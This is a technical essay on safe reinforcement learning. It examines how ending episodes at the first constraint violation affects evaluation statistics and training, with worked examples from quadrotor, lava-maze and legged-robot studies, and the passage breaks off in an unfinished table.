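A tester can run the policy before choosing between the rules. The policy chooses each action from its past observations and, if it is random, some random numbers. The simulator then calculates the next state from the present state, the action and further random numbers. Two runs, one under each rule, can have the same starting state and use the same random numbers.

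The runs begin in the same state. If they have matched up to some step and neither has stopped, the policy receives the same observations and random numbers, so it picks the same action and the simulator produces the same next state. By induction, the runs match up to and including the first violation, after which one ends and the other continues. The terminated run is therefore the first T steps of the continued run, or all of it if no violation occurs.

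Anyone with a complete log of the continued run can cut it at the first violation to get exactly what a terminated test would have recorded. That includes the reward before the first violation, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) report in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But a terminated run can't be used to recover what would have happened after the violation. For example, terminated runs of policy B and its quickly recovering variant can be identical, in which case no calculation from those runs can distinguish the two policies.

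The argument has conditions, and common software breaks some of them:

- The policy must stay fixed during the test and carry no memory from one episode to the next. The drone-racing competition would not qualify, because its controllers could learn between flights.
- The stopping rule must not enter the policy's observations. A policy that receives a signal such as "this episode ends at a violation" may fly differently when the signal changes.
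- Each episode needs its own random seed. If all episodes draw from one stream of random numbers, a terminated episode uses fewer of them, and every later episode starts differently.
- The simulator has to be reproducible. Some parallel physics and neural-network calculations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time, and small differences can grow within an episode.
- The log must hold the cost and reward of every step, with the true state at the violation. If a terminated test adds a penalty to the last reward, the tester has to add the same penalty when cutting the log.

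Tetteh and Fleming's procedure comes close to meeting these conditions. They reset test episode i with seed 1000 + i and use the policy's average action instead of a random one. If a tester cannot match the seeds, stopping and continuing will not give matching results in each episode, but the first-violation probability is still the same under both rules, so the results will agree on average over enough episodes. The part of the episode after the violation must also be physically meaningful, which it may not be after a crash.

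Researchers already separate the two kinds of stopping in training. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a constraint violation counts as termination only in the objective that the algorithm maximises. It does not reset the simulator, so the episode runs until the environment ends it.

The one good statistical reason to stop at the first violation is that continuing uses more simulation. With 25,000 steps, we can run 100 continued episodes of policy A or about 272 terminated ones. The standard error of A's estimated first-violation probability, the typical size of the sampling error, is 2.7 percentage points with continuation and 1.7 with termination. For policy B, it only falls from 4.9 points to 4.3 with termination, because most of B's episodes run to the end under both rules. If only the first violation matters and each step takes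 a lot of computation, termination gives more precision for the same computation. If steps take little computation, it seems hard to justify discarding what happens after the first violation.

### Survival curves and interrupted flights

Episodes in real tests sometimes end early, for example because a battery runs low or the laboratory closes. If a flight ends this way after 150 steps without a violation, the tester doesn't know whether one would have occurred later. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

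The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, uses the clean part of a censored flight without guessing the rest. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026), a study of when to replace machines, gives the formula. At each time tⱼ when a failure occurs, let dⱼ be the number of failures and nⱼ the number of machines still running just before. The estimated survival probability is

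Ŝ(t) = the product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all failure times tⱼ up to t.

Suppose a tester makes ten flights, each planned to last 250 steps. Three have their first violation at steps 50, 100 and 200. Four have no violation before a low battery ends them after step 150, and three finish without a violation. At step 50, ten flights are at risk and nine continue without a violation, so the fraction is 9/10. At step 100, nine are at risk and the fraction is 8/9. By step 200 the four interrupted flights have also dropped out, so only four are at risk and the fraction is 3/4. The product of these fractions is 0.6, so the estimated probability of a violation within 250 steps is 40%. Counting the interrupted flights as successes would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

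The area under the survival curve up to the horizon is the restricted mean survival time, which equals the mean episode length under termination. In this example it is 205 steps. Averaging the lengths of the ten flights as flown gives only 170 steps, because this treats a low battery as a violation. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) describes the same error, in which estimators that treat the censoring time as the event time systematically underestimate survival.

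The method assumes independent censoring, meaning that the reason for the interruption is unrelated to the risk. This is probably true when a flat battery ends the flight, but not when an operator lands the drone whenever it starts to wobble. Those landings remove exactly the flights that were about to fail, so the curve will understate the risk.

A time limit needs different treatment from a finished task. If every flight is due to last 250 steps, the curve at step 250 is the share of flights without a violation, and the limit causes no trouble. But if a drone reaches its goal at step 180 and switches off, it can't violate a constraint after that. A tester who marks that flight as censored will estimate how safe the drone would have been if it had kept flying, rather than how often a mission includes a violation.

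*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) makes a similar distinction when measuring how long a real robot arm takes to move objects between bins. The event is a success, so the paper treats a time-out as censored because the robot might still have succeeded. It assigns an infinite success time to an object lost outside the workspace because the robot could not succeed even with more time.

A tester can also use the same curves to estimate the hazard at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates it for language-model agents whose episodes end when they make a claim, with censoring at 20 steps. It fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a separate baseline for each step and terms for the language model and the experimental conditions. A tester could fit the same kind of regression to first violations to see whether they are more likely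 at take-off or in the last turn of the figure of eight.

A whole curve is also less likely to mislead than one point on it, because curves can cross. Suppose one policy breaks a limit at take-off in 20% of flights and is otherwise safe, while another has policy B's steady hazard of 0.2% per step. In a 100-step test, the second policy looks slightly safer, with violations in 18% of flights. In a 250-step test, the second has violations in 39% of flights and the first still has them in 20%. Arkhangelskiy found a similar disagreement in measurements of success times, where a policy called ACT ranked third by one summary of the curves and first by another summary of the same curves.

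### What a clean record can establish

The first-violation probability can be above zero even if a test has no violations. If that probability is p, then n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. After 100 clean episodes the true probability could still be nearly 3%, and after ten it could be 26% (the approximation gives 30%). To show at the same confidence level that a policy fails in fewer than 5% of episodes, the threshold in *SafeExplorer*, a tester needs 59 clean episodes in a row.

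The stopping rule doesn't affect this bound, because an episode with no violations runs to its end under either rule. The episodes do need to be independent samples of the conditions of interest. Flying a deterministic policy a hundred times from the same start with the same seed produces the same result each time, so those hundred episodes count as only one sample.

The bound also applies to a trained policy, not to the method that produced it. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm had no violations on HalfCheetah in 100 test episodes for each of three training seeds. The upper limit is therefore about 3% for each policy and about 1% for the average of the three. But three seeds give only three observations of the training method, so a fourth could still produce a much worse policy.

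Violations at different steps of the same episode are usually not independent. In 100 continued episodes of policy B there are 25,000 steps, of which about 21% are violations. If every step were a separate observation, the standard error would be about 0.26 percentage points. The true figure is about 3.2 points, roughly 12 times larger, because one early failure can produce up to 250 violating steps. Arkhangelskiy handles the same problem in the robot-arm data with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole episodes at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result for each sample, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Under termination each episode has at most one violation, which makes the problem milder, but resampling whole episodes is still the safe default.

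### Averages over episodes of unequal length

Termination produces episodes of different lengths, which affects how a tester should average rewards as well as violations. If policies A and B both earn one point per step, their average returns are 92 and 197 under termination, but both are 250 under continuation. The returns under termination differ only because A's episodes end sooner on average. A reader who sees this difference beside a difference in violation counts may treat it as a second advantage for B, although both differences come from the same early endings.

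Dividing each episode's total by its own length before averaging does not solve the problem, because short episodes then count as much as long ones. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) defines an episodic cost rate as the number of cost signals divided by the episode's length. Suppose one episode ends with a violation at step 5 and another runs for 250 steps without one. Their rates, 20% and 0%, average to 10%, yet there was one violation in 255 steps, or 0.4%. Under termination, the average per-episode rate is 4.6% for policy A, whose true hazard is 1%, and 1.1% for policy B, whose true hazard is 0.2%. Dividing total violations by total steps avoids this. The two calculations agree if all episodes have the same length.

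Even the pooled calculation can mislead for rewards. Suppose a drone earns nothing for its first 50 steps, while it climbs to the path, and one point per step after that. A 250-step flight without a violation earns 200 points, or 0.8 per step. If one flight ends at step 50 and another runs to the end, the average of the two rates is 0.4 and the pooled rate is 200 points in 300 steps, or 0.67. Both rates are too low because stopping the first flight removed only steps that would have earned points. The drone would earn 0.8 per step if both flights continued and the violation did not affect its later flying.

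A related bias comes from running many simulators side by side and averaging the episodes that finish first. If a tester starts 100 copies of policy B with termination and looks at the results after 100 steps, about 18 episodes will have finished, all of them in violations. The failure rate then appears to be 100%, but the true rate over a full episode is 39%. The tester can avoid this bias by fixing the list of episodes in advance and waiting for all of them to end.

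## What an agent should learn when a violation ends the episode

The calculations so far held the policy fixed. In training, the policy changes in response to reward, and the agent receives no more reward once an episode ends, so the stopping rule becomes part of the problem the agent solves. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose ending a training episode as soon as the agent exceeds its permitted cost. They argue that people tend to stop as soon as they meet danger and rarely learn to behave safely in the middle of it. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy under this rule is also the best policy for the original constrained problem.

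### The early-terminated problem

Sun and colleagues start from a constrained problem with a fixed horizon, in which each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. From this they build an early-terminated MDP (ET-MDP), which has no separate constraint.

They add one state, s_e, which the agent cannot leave once it arrives. They also add a running total of the cost, b = c₁ + … + c_t, because whether an episode should end depends on everything the agent has done so far, not just on its present state. The transitions and rewards then depend on whether this total has passed the limit d:

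- While b ≤ d, the next state and the reward are the same as in the original problem.
- Once b > d, the next state is s_e and the reward is r_e, a number that the designer chooses.

A quadrotor enters s_e at its first step above the ceiling if d is 0, and at its sixth if d is 5.

The agent receives r_e on every remaining step under the written definition, but only once in the proof and the pseudocode. With r_e = −1 and a horizon of 250 steps, the penalty for a violation at step 50 totals about 200 points under the definition and 1 point under the proof. The calculations below follow the proof and apply r_e once.

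### How negative the terminal reward must be

According to Proposition 1, if r_e is far enough below zero, the optimal policy of the ET-MDP is also the optimal policy of the original problem.

The proof sorts policies into those that stay within the limit and those that exceed it. A policy that stays within the limit never reaches s_e, so it visits the same states and earns the same return in both problems. Call the best such return V. A policy that exceeds the limit at step h earns r₁ + … + r_h, followed by r_e. Let U be the most that any violating policy can collect up to its violation. The best return in the ET-MDP is then

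max(V, U + r_e).

Lowering r_e reduces the second term as far as the designer likes and leaves V unchanged. The safe policy wins when

r_e < V − U.

For example, if the best safe return is 20 and a violating route earns 30 before it ends, r_e must be below −10. At −9 the violating route scores 21, which is still more than 20, but at −11 it scores only 19. This holds only if at least one policy stays within the limit, since otherwise V does not exist.

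When a violation ends the episode, reward that the violating route would have earned later does not count. Suppose that route is 10 points ahead of the safe route's total when the violation occurs, and would earn another 200 if the episode continued. To make the safe route better, a single penalty would have to exceed 210 points if the episode continued, but only 10 if it ended.

A designer rarely knows V or U, but can often bound them. If each of 250 steps pays between 0 and 1, a violating policy can collect at most 250 and a safe one at least 0, so any r_e below −250 will work. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a much smaller penalty by assuming that once a violation is unavoidable, it will happen within H* steps. Their example is a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Their problem has no randomness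 and no fixed end, and it discounts a reward t steps away by γᵗ. An agent that violates the constraint stays in the unsafe state and pays a penalty on every later step. The penalty per step must exceed

(r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the result is about 0.106 per step, which is equivalent to a single payment of 10.6. This is far less than 250 because the comparison starts at the last moment when the agent can still stay safe. From there, the unsafe choice can gain only about ten steps of reward before the penalty begins.

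A delay between losing control and the recorded failure can sharply raise the penalty needed. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and gains one per unit of time while falling off the near edge. With the paper's settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 39 if it takes three, because discounting makes a later penalty count for less at the edge. The paper concludes that if one state from which failure is unavoidable leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. For a drone that can no longer avoid the roof, a penalty at the height limit would therefore work better than the same penalty at the crash.

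### When the end of an episode is a relief

An agent receives no reward after termination apart from r_e. Missing the remaining steps lowers its return if their rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative. A diagnostic task in *DERAIL* (2020) reduces the problem to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. It should keep alternating if every step gives +1 and leave immediately if every step gives −1.

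Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this bias in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from demonstrations. Many algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to the state after an episode ends. A reward that is always positive then encourages the agent to prolong the episode, even if it should finish the task quickly, while one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode. In one method they examined, rewards can be positive or negative, but they tend to be negative early in training, when the agent's behaviour is easy to distinguish from the expert's. Agents commonly learned to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the ended state, which plays the same role as r_e.

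The negative rewards in safe-control-gym can have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues calculate them from a quadratic cost, which adds half the weighted squared error in the system's state to a similar term for the control input. Suppose a quadrotor must hover at a height of one metre for 360 steps, with limits at 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and only the height error counts, with a weight of 1. Gusts keep a competent policy about 20 centimetres from its target, so it loses ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 points per step, or 7.2 in total. Another policy climbs steadily to the upper limit in 30 steps, losing about 1.3 points, and then stays just above it, losing another 0.125 points per step.

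| Rule | Return from hovering | Return from climbing out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation, no penalty | −7.2 | −42.6 |
| Termination, r_e = 0 | −7.2 | −1.3 |
| Termination, r_e = −10 | −7.2 | −11.3 |

If episodes continue after a violation, the agent has no reason to leave the band, even without a penalty. Sun and colleagues call such a constraint loose, because the best policy for the task already satisfies it. If a violation ends the episode without a penalty, climbing out of the band becomes the better choice. Staying inside is better only if r_e is below about −5.9.

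That threshold applies to an agent that can already hover well, because Proposition 1 compares a violating policy with the best safe policy. Early in training, the agent may not have found that policy yet. It might stay 40 centimetres from the target on average and lose 28.8 points per episode. Climbing out would then still give a higher return at r_e = −10, and the terminal reward would have to be below about −27.5 to prevent it.

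The lava maze in Sun and colleagues' tests has the same feature. The agent loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches its target, so an agent that never finds the target loses 3.2 points over 32 steps. If the lava were six steps away and r_e were −1, an agent that walked into it would lose only 1.6 points. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10, so even an agent that never finds the target does better by waiting than by entering the lava.

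Another remedy is to add a constant to every reward. If the hovering task gave one extra point per step, the competent policy would score 352.8 and the climbing policy about 29, so ending the episode early would greatly reduce the return even with r_e = 0. Adding a constant does not change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, but it can when episodes end early. The classic cart-pole reward of one point per upright step already gives longer episodes a higher return.

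Changing r_e affects the task reward less directly than adding a constant, but the penalty must be larger when rewards are negative. Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalty for a simplified satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range. With no task reward, any positive penalty was enough. When they subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136.

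These calculations also depend on the software reporting the violation as a termination. If it reports a truncation, the agent learns as if the flight had continued, and only r_e discourages the violation.

### When every policy carries some risk

In the deterministic problem of Proposition 1, a policy either violates the limit or does not. In a stochastic problem, a policy may violate the limit in only a few episodes, and the penalty affects its average return in proportion to how often that happens.

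If a fully safe policy exists, a large enough penalty can still make it the best choice. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a study of agents that can defer to a human overseer, proves this for cases where every unsafe policy has at least a fixed probability η of violating the constraint. The penalty must exceed a threshold proportional to 1/η. For example, if an unsafe policy earns 10 points more than the safe one, the penalty must exceed 10 if the unsafe policy violates the constraint in every episode, and 1,000 if it does so in only 1% of episodes.

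The harder case is when no policy is fully safe, such as when a drone flies in strong gusts. Suppose a cautious policy has an average return of 40 before penalties and violates the limit in 1% of episodes, while a normal one has a return of 100 and violates it in 2%. With a penalty p, their scores are 40 − 0.01p and 100 − 0.02p, so the cautious policy scores higher once p exceeds 6,000. If the safety requirement permits violations in up to 2% of episodes, an agent that learns the cautious policy gives up 60 points of average return to be safer than required.

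A low penalty creates the opposite problem. Add a reckless policy with a return of 130 and a 5% violation rate:

| Penalty | Cautious (1%) | Normal (2%) | Reckless (5%) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 90 | 105 | Reckless |
| 3,000 | 10 | 40 | −20 | Normal |
| 10,000 | −60 | −100 | −370 | Cautious |

Only penalties between 1,000 and 6,000 lead to the policy that the 2% requirement calls for. In the deterministic case the designer could pick a very negative r_e, but here the penalty can also be too large. To find the right range, the designer must know the risks and returns of policies that the agent has not yet learned.

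For some requirements, no single penalty is enough. Suppose the permitted violation rate is 1.5% and only the cautious and normal policies are available. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a return of 70 and meets the limit exactly. At a penalty of 6,000, both policies and every mixture of them score −20, so the agent has no reason to choose the equal mixture. At any other penalty, one policy scores higher than the other, and the agent should always use it. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk. They also expect a failure penalty to make the policy worse at its task when risk is unavoidable.

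Some researchers want the most cautious policy. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe end, whatever the reward. Their penalty is

(R_min − R_max) × D / C,

where R_min and R_max bound the reward per step, D is the longest expected time to any end, and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe end. With rewards between 0 and 1, D = 250 and C = 0.01, the unsafe end should pay −25,000. In the example above, this would select the cautious policy. It is a sensible choice if violations kill people, but under a 2% requirement it solves a different problem.

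The trade-off remains if a violation ends the episode only with some probability. When that probability grows with the size of the violation, the best policy will generally accept some violations in exchange for reward, according to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026).

The learning process can also make an agent overcautious, even if a fully safe policy exists. In the exact theory of Massiani and colleagues, raising the penalty above the threshold does no harm. But Sun and colleagues found that more negative values of r_e gave lower costs and lower task rewards on three navigation tasks. They describe two of these tasks as stochastic, so Proposition 1 does not cover them, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of unavoidable risk from those of imperfect learning. In a grid-world example from *Safety Representations for Safer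 Policy Learning* (2025), the agent has to cross an island without entering the water. Penalties from early failures led it to avoid the water but never complete the task.

### Turning a budget into zero tolerance

The constrained problem limits the average cost across episodes, whereas the ET-MDP ends an individual episode when that episode's cost exceeds the limit. These rules can disagree only when episodes differ. The two drones in the earlier example both average five violating steps per episode, so both satisfy the average constraint if d is 5. However, only the drone that commits all its violations in every tenth episode triggers termination. The ET-MDP therefore matches a stricter formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1.

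The difference between limiting average cost and limiting each episode's cost is clearest in PointGather, one of Sun and colleagues' test tasks, where a simulated robot collects apples among bombs. Each bomb it hits incurs a cost of 1. If the budget of 0.1 applies to the average, the robot may hit one bomb in every ten episodes. If it applies to each episode, the first bomb always exceeds the budget and ends the episode, so no hits are tolerated.

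Proposition 1 considers only policies that ignore the running total b, which is a problem when the budget is one or more. Suppose a robot passes the same hazard twice and has a budget of one violation. If it tracks b, it can cut through the hazard the first time and go around it the second. A robot that ignores b has to do the same thing both times, so it can't take the shortcut without exceeding its budget. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that policies need this information in practice and recommend giving them the remaining budget and time. The agent can then do better than the policy in the proposition, so the two problems no longer have the same solution. This difficulty doesn't arise with zero tolerance, because b is always 0 until the episode ends.

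Sun and colleagues therefore often replaced the budget with zero tolerance, even in navigation tasks with budgets of 25 and 50, and report good results. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward, and Sun and colleagues give an example where the loss is severe. The agent starts inside a rectangle whose border is a forbidden region. A budget of 1 lets it cross the border once and collect reward outside. With zero tolerance, each attempt to leave ends the episode, so the agent never learns how to behave outside.

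If the agent can earn 30 points outside the safe region and 2 inside it, zero tolerance reduces the best possible return from 32 to 2. Making r_e less negative would not help, because the episode would still end before the agent reached the larger reward, so the designer has to restore the violation budget. Sun and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, but one could arise if a delivery drone has to cross a noise-restricted zone briefly to reach its customer.

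### What the regret bound covers

Ending episodes early may also help an agent learn from fewer episodes. Sun and colleagues measure this with regret, the total reward lost during training compared with using the best policy from the start. They rely on Wen and Van Roy's results for problems without randomness, from *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*. For a problem with |S| states, |A| actions, a horizon of H steps and rewards no larger than R in size, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm makes mistakes in at most |S||A|H episodes. Each of these loses at most 2RH, so the regret is at most 2R|S||A|H². Sun and colleagues omit R and one factor of H when they quote this bound, but the omissions cancel in the ratio they calculate.

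That ratio is Corollary 1. Let |S_c| be the number of forbidden states. The ET-MDP replaces all of them with the single state s_e, which leaves |S| − |S_c| + 1 states. According to the corollary, the worst-case regret of any algorithm for the original problem is larger than that of a suitable ET-MDP algorithm by a factor of at least

|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1).

The benefit depends on what fraction of the states are forbidden. With 1,000 states, the factor is about 2.5 if 600 are forbidden, but only about 1.01 if ten are.

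The corollary assumes that an agent can never return to a permitted state after entering a forbidden one. This is true of a wrecked vehicle but not of a quadrotor slightly above its ceiling, which can descend below it and earn more reward. If the agent can recover, it may have something worth learning from the forbidden states, as in the example of the rectangle.

The comparison is also weak because its ratio uses the worst cases of two different problems. The lower bound for the original problem comes from a case where the constraint is so loose that every policy satisfies it, whereas the upper bound for the ET-MDP comes from a case with forbidden states. On the same problem, an algorithm that observes the cost could let each episode continue but ignore everything after the first violation. It would then learn from the same steps as an ET-MDP algorithm and should need no more episodes. The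 corollary's advantage comes from not learning about the forbidden states, which does not require stopping the simulator. Sun and colleagues separately point out that stopping does save simulation steps.

The bound also does not apply to every learning algorithm. Wen and Van Roy's method initially treats untried actions as the best possible, which leads it to explore systematically. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013), a longer version of their paper, describes a chain of |S| states with a reward only at the far end. An agent that explores at random needs 2^(|S|−1) episodes on average to find the reward, or more than 500,000 for a chain of 20 states. Sun and colleagues trained neural networks with a different algorithm, and only experiments can show whether early termination speeds up its learning. They found that ending episodes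 at violations confines a randomly exploring agent to a small part of its surroundings, which can make learning harder.

### Actions that the training never scores

With zero tolerance, every action above the quadrotor's ceiling leads to the same state, s_e, and the same reward. Suppose two policies behave identically inside the height band, but above it one cuts thrust and the other climbs at full power. They have the same return in the ET-MDP from every permitted starting point, so the training reward does not favor the policy that recovers.

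Sun and colleagues consider it unnecessary to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. This is true of the optimal policy in Proposition 1, but a neural network only approximates that policy. Massiani and colleagues note that their exact analysis does not hold for such approximations, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety. A trained policy that is slightly wrong near the ceiling may cross it once the filter is off. Its behaviour from then on depends on how the network generalises to states where its choice of action never mattered during training.

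Yu, Ma and colleagues started about a third of their training episodes outside the permitted band, which gave the agent a chance to practise returning. Under a zero-tolerance ET-MDP, those episodes would end before it could try. A positive budget allows some practice until it runs out. A budget of five violating steps gives the quadrotor a tenth of a second, which may be too short to stop a fast climb and return below the ceiling.

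## Experiments that train with and without termination

In theory, the early-terminated problem has the same optimal policy as the original constrained problem if the penalty is large enough. But an agent has to find that policy by trial and error, and the termination rule affects what it experiences while learning. Some simulated robots learned their task only when violations ended their training episodes, while others learned nothing under nearly the same rule.

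### A lava maze and robots that fall

Sun and colleagues tested early termination in a square maze, 16 units wide, with forbidden areas of lava. The agent starts in the centre and can move at most one unit in each direction per step. It has 32 steps and earns 30 points for each one it spends on a target at the right-hand edge. Their agent, Context TD3, combines the standard algorithm TD3 with a recurrent network that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. They compared it with plain TD3 and with two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, that handle the cost limit directly. PPO-Lag raises a penalty while the cost exceeds the limit.

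| Algorithm | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Context TD3 with termination | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| PPO-Lag | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

Context TD3 did much better than the other agents, but termination is only one of the differences between them. Context TD3 also has the recurrent network, which helps even without a safety constraint, since Context TD3 beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 ordinary control tasks. If plain TD3 also trained with termination, as the paper's discussion of its weaknesses suggests, the improvement from 2 successes to 10 came from the network alone.

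A test with three simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker and Humanoid) isolates the effect of termination better. Sun and colleagues trained TD3 and Context TD3 on each robot, both with episodes that ended at a fall and with episodes that continued after one. Both algorithms learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. The training reward left out the usual bonus for each step a robot stays up, so the result does not depend on losing that bonus.

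Termination probably helps because it gives the agent more useful data. A robot that falls after 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode spends the other 98% of the episode on the ground, where it learns little about walking. Ending the episode at the fall replaces those 980 steps with dozens of new attempts. This can help even when safety is not at issue. In *The Courage to Stop* (2025), agents that could abandon unproductive episodes needed fewer samples to learn.

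A constraint against falling conflicts little with the task of running, because a robot on the ground cannot run and the best runner avoids falling anyway. A quadrotor above its height limit still flies and collects reward, so its steps there are not wasted as a fallen robot's are. The walking result is therefore weak evidence about constraints that conflict with the task.

### Limited state visitation

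Termination also takes away experience an agent could have used. Sun and colleagues plotted where a randomly moving agent went in a small map with strips of lava. When the agent could ignore the lava, it spread over the map, but when lava ended the episode, it stayed in a small area around its starting point. They call this limited state visitation and consider it the main obstacle to training with early termination.

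Ending episodes at the first violation can make a target very hard to find. Suppose the way to the target leads through five gaps in the lava, and a random agent gets through each with probability 30%. If touching the lava ends the episode, the agent reaches the target in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of episodes. If the episode continues, the agent can cross the lava, find the target, and later learn from the cost signal to go around.

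Starting position matters for the same reason. When Sun and colleagues always started the agent in the centre of the map, Context TD3 did much better than plain TD3. They compared this with a version that started each episode at a random place, so that the agent saw the whole map even if its episodes were short. They attribute the advantage of Context TD3's recurrent network to better generalisation from the few states the agent has visited. Memory should not otherwise matter, because the agent's current position is all it needs to choose a move.

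### Whether termination capped the reported costs

Sun and colleagues also trained with zero tolerance on three navigation tasks: a point robot among hazards, a car in the same setting, and PointGather. Context TD3 had the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three. On the car task, zero tolerance gave more reward and less cost than training with the original budget and showing the agent how much of it remained.

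The low costs are hard to interpret because the paper gives no separate rule for measuring them. Its pseudocode ends an episode at the first cost, and according to a caption on the maze results, costs are zero "under our ETMDP settings". If the navigation costs also come from terminated episodes, none could exceed 1 at a cost of 1 per violation. A car that drove into a hazard in every episode would then have a cost of 1 against a budget of 50, while a competing algorithm whose episodes continued could add to its cost on each of about 1,000 steps.

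This problem affects PointGather less. Its budget is 0.1, so even a capped average below that would mean the robot hit a bomb in fewer than 10% of episodes.

The rewards are stronger evidence than the costs. In these tasks, a longer episode gives the robot more time to reach goals or collect apples, so if termination was on during the measurement, it would have tended to lower Context TD3's reward. Context TD3 still earned more reward.

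### The quadrotor that did not converge

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the opposite result with their quadrotor, where training without a filter failed to converge when violations ended episodes. They report this in one sentence, without learning curves or a count of failed runs. They do not say how many versions of the termination rule they tried or whether they also penalized the violations that ended episodes.

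For the rule itself, they cite a 2018 paper by Li, Kalabić and Chu, *Safe Reinforcement Learning: Learning with Supervision Using a Constraint-Admissible Set*. They say it ended episodes at violations, replaced the reward there with a penalty, and filtered the agent's actions during training. The filter changes how often the rule applies. With a filter on, 0.22% of the quadrotor's training steps broke a limit. Even if those steps were spread evenly, episodes that stopped at the first one would average about 190 of their 250 steps. The convergence failure occurred in training without a filter, so it need not contradict the 2018 paper.

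The quadrotor result is harder to reconcile with the successes in the maze and the walking tasks. The sign of the reward can't explain the difference. The quadrotor's reward is always positive, so the agent has no incentive to end an episode early. The maze is the task with negative rewards, at least until the agent finds the target, and termination worked there.

The difference in starting states is a better candidate explanation. The maze agent starts in the centre, clear of the lava. In the standard quadrotor training, an episode may begin anywhere within the limits, including in states where no action can prevent a violation, such as climbing fast just below the upper height limit. With termination, such an episode ends within a few steps whatever the agent does. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training converged markedly better when episodes started only from states their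 filter could certify as safe, although they tested this with episodes that continued after a violation.

The task is also unusually poorly suited to termination. Each lap of the figure of eight takes five seconds and reaches two metres to either side, and the speed limit is two metres per second. If the path's sideways position follows a sine wave, as in the simplest figure of eight, a drone that tracks it perfectly reaches 2.5 metres per second at the centre. The drone exceeds the speed limit for 41% of the lap and the position limit for another 20%. It never stays within both limits for more than about half a second, or 24 steps, so with termination, an agent that got better at following the path would have shorter episodes.

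Drones that trained and flew with the filter earned about 214 of 250 points without violations, so a good safe policy did exist. The difficulty was finding one from very short episodes, which is the limited state visitation that Sun and colleagues describe. They overcame it with a recurrent network, whereas the quadrotor experiment used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from its latest batch of experience. Plain TD3 succeeded in only two of ten attempts in the maze, so the two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Nobody has tested Context TD3 on the quadrotor task, or the quadrotor with early stopping and safe starts but no filter. Either experiment would help identify the cause.

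### Making the loss proportional to the violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, replaced the all-or-nothing ending with a graded one. They trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, under more than 60 constraint terms covering joint torques, collisions, foot forces and style of walking. At each step the method calculates a termination probability

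δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1).

Here vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it does not exceed it. The scale mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest probability that the constraint can produce. The learning algorithm then multiplies the reward at that step, and all reward after it, by 1 − δ.

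Suppose the limit on a joint's torque is 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 3.5, the largest recent excess mᵢ is 1, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.5/1 = 0.125. A step that would have been worth 80.2 points, counting later reward, is worth 70.2. With hard termination it would be worth nothing. As the robot improves, mᵢ shrinks, so the same excess of 0.5 newton-metres produces a larger δ and takes more away from the step's value.

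The simulator keeps running after a violation, so the robot goes on moving and collecting experience, but the learning algorithm counts only part of the later reward. This gives the robot a reason to recover, which hard termination does not. For example, a quadrotor might be 40 centimetres above its limit, with pᵢ = 0.25 and mᵢ = 1 metre. If it descends, so that its next three violations are 30, 20 and 10 centimetres, it keeps 86% of its later reward. If it climbs, so that they are 50, 60 and 70 centimetres, it keeps 61%. Under hard termination it keeps 0% in both cases, because it is still outside its limits at the next step.

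Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each:

| Method | Reward | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward (modelled on the ET-MDP) | 0 | – |
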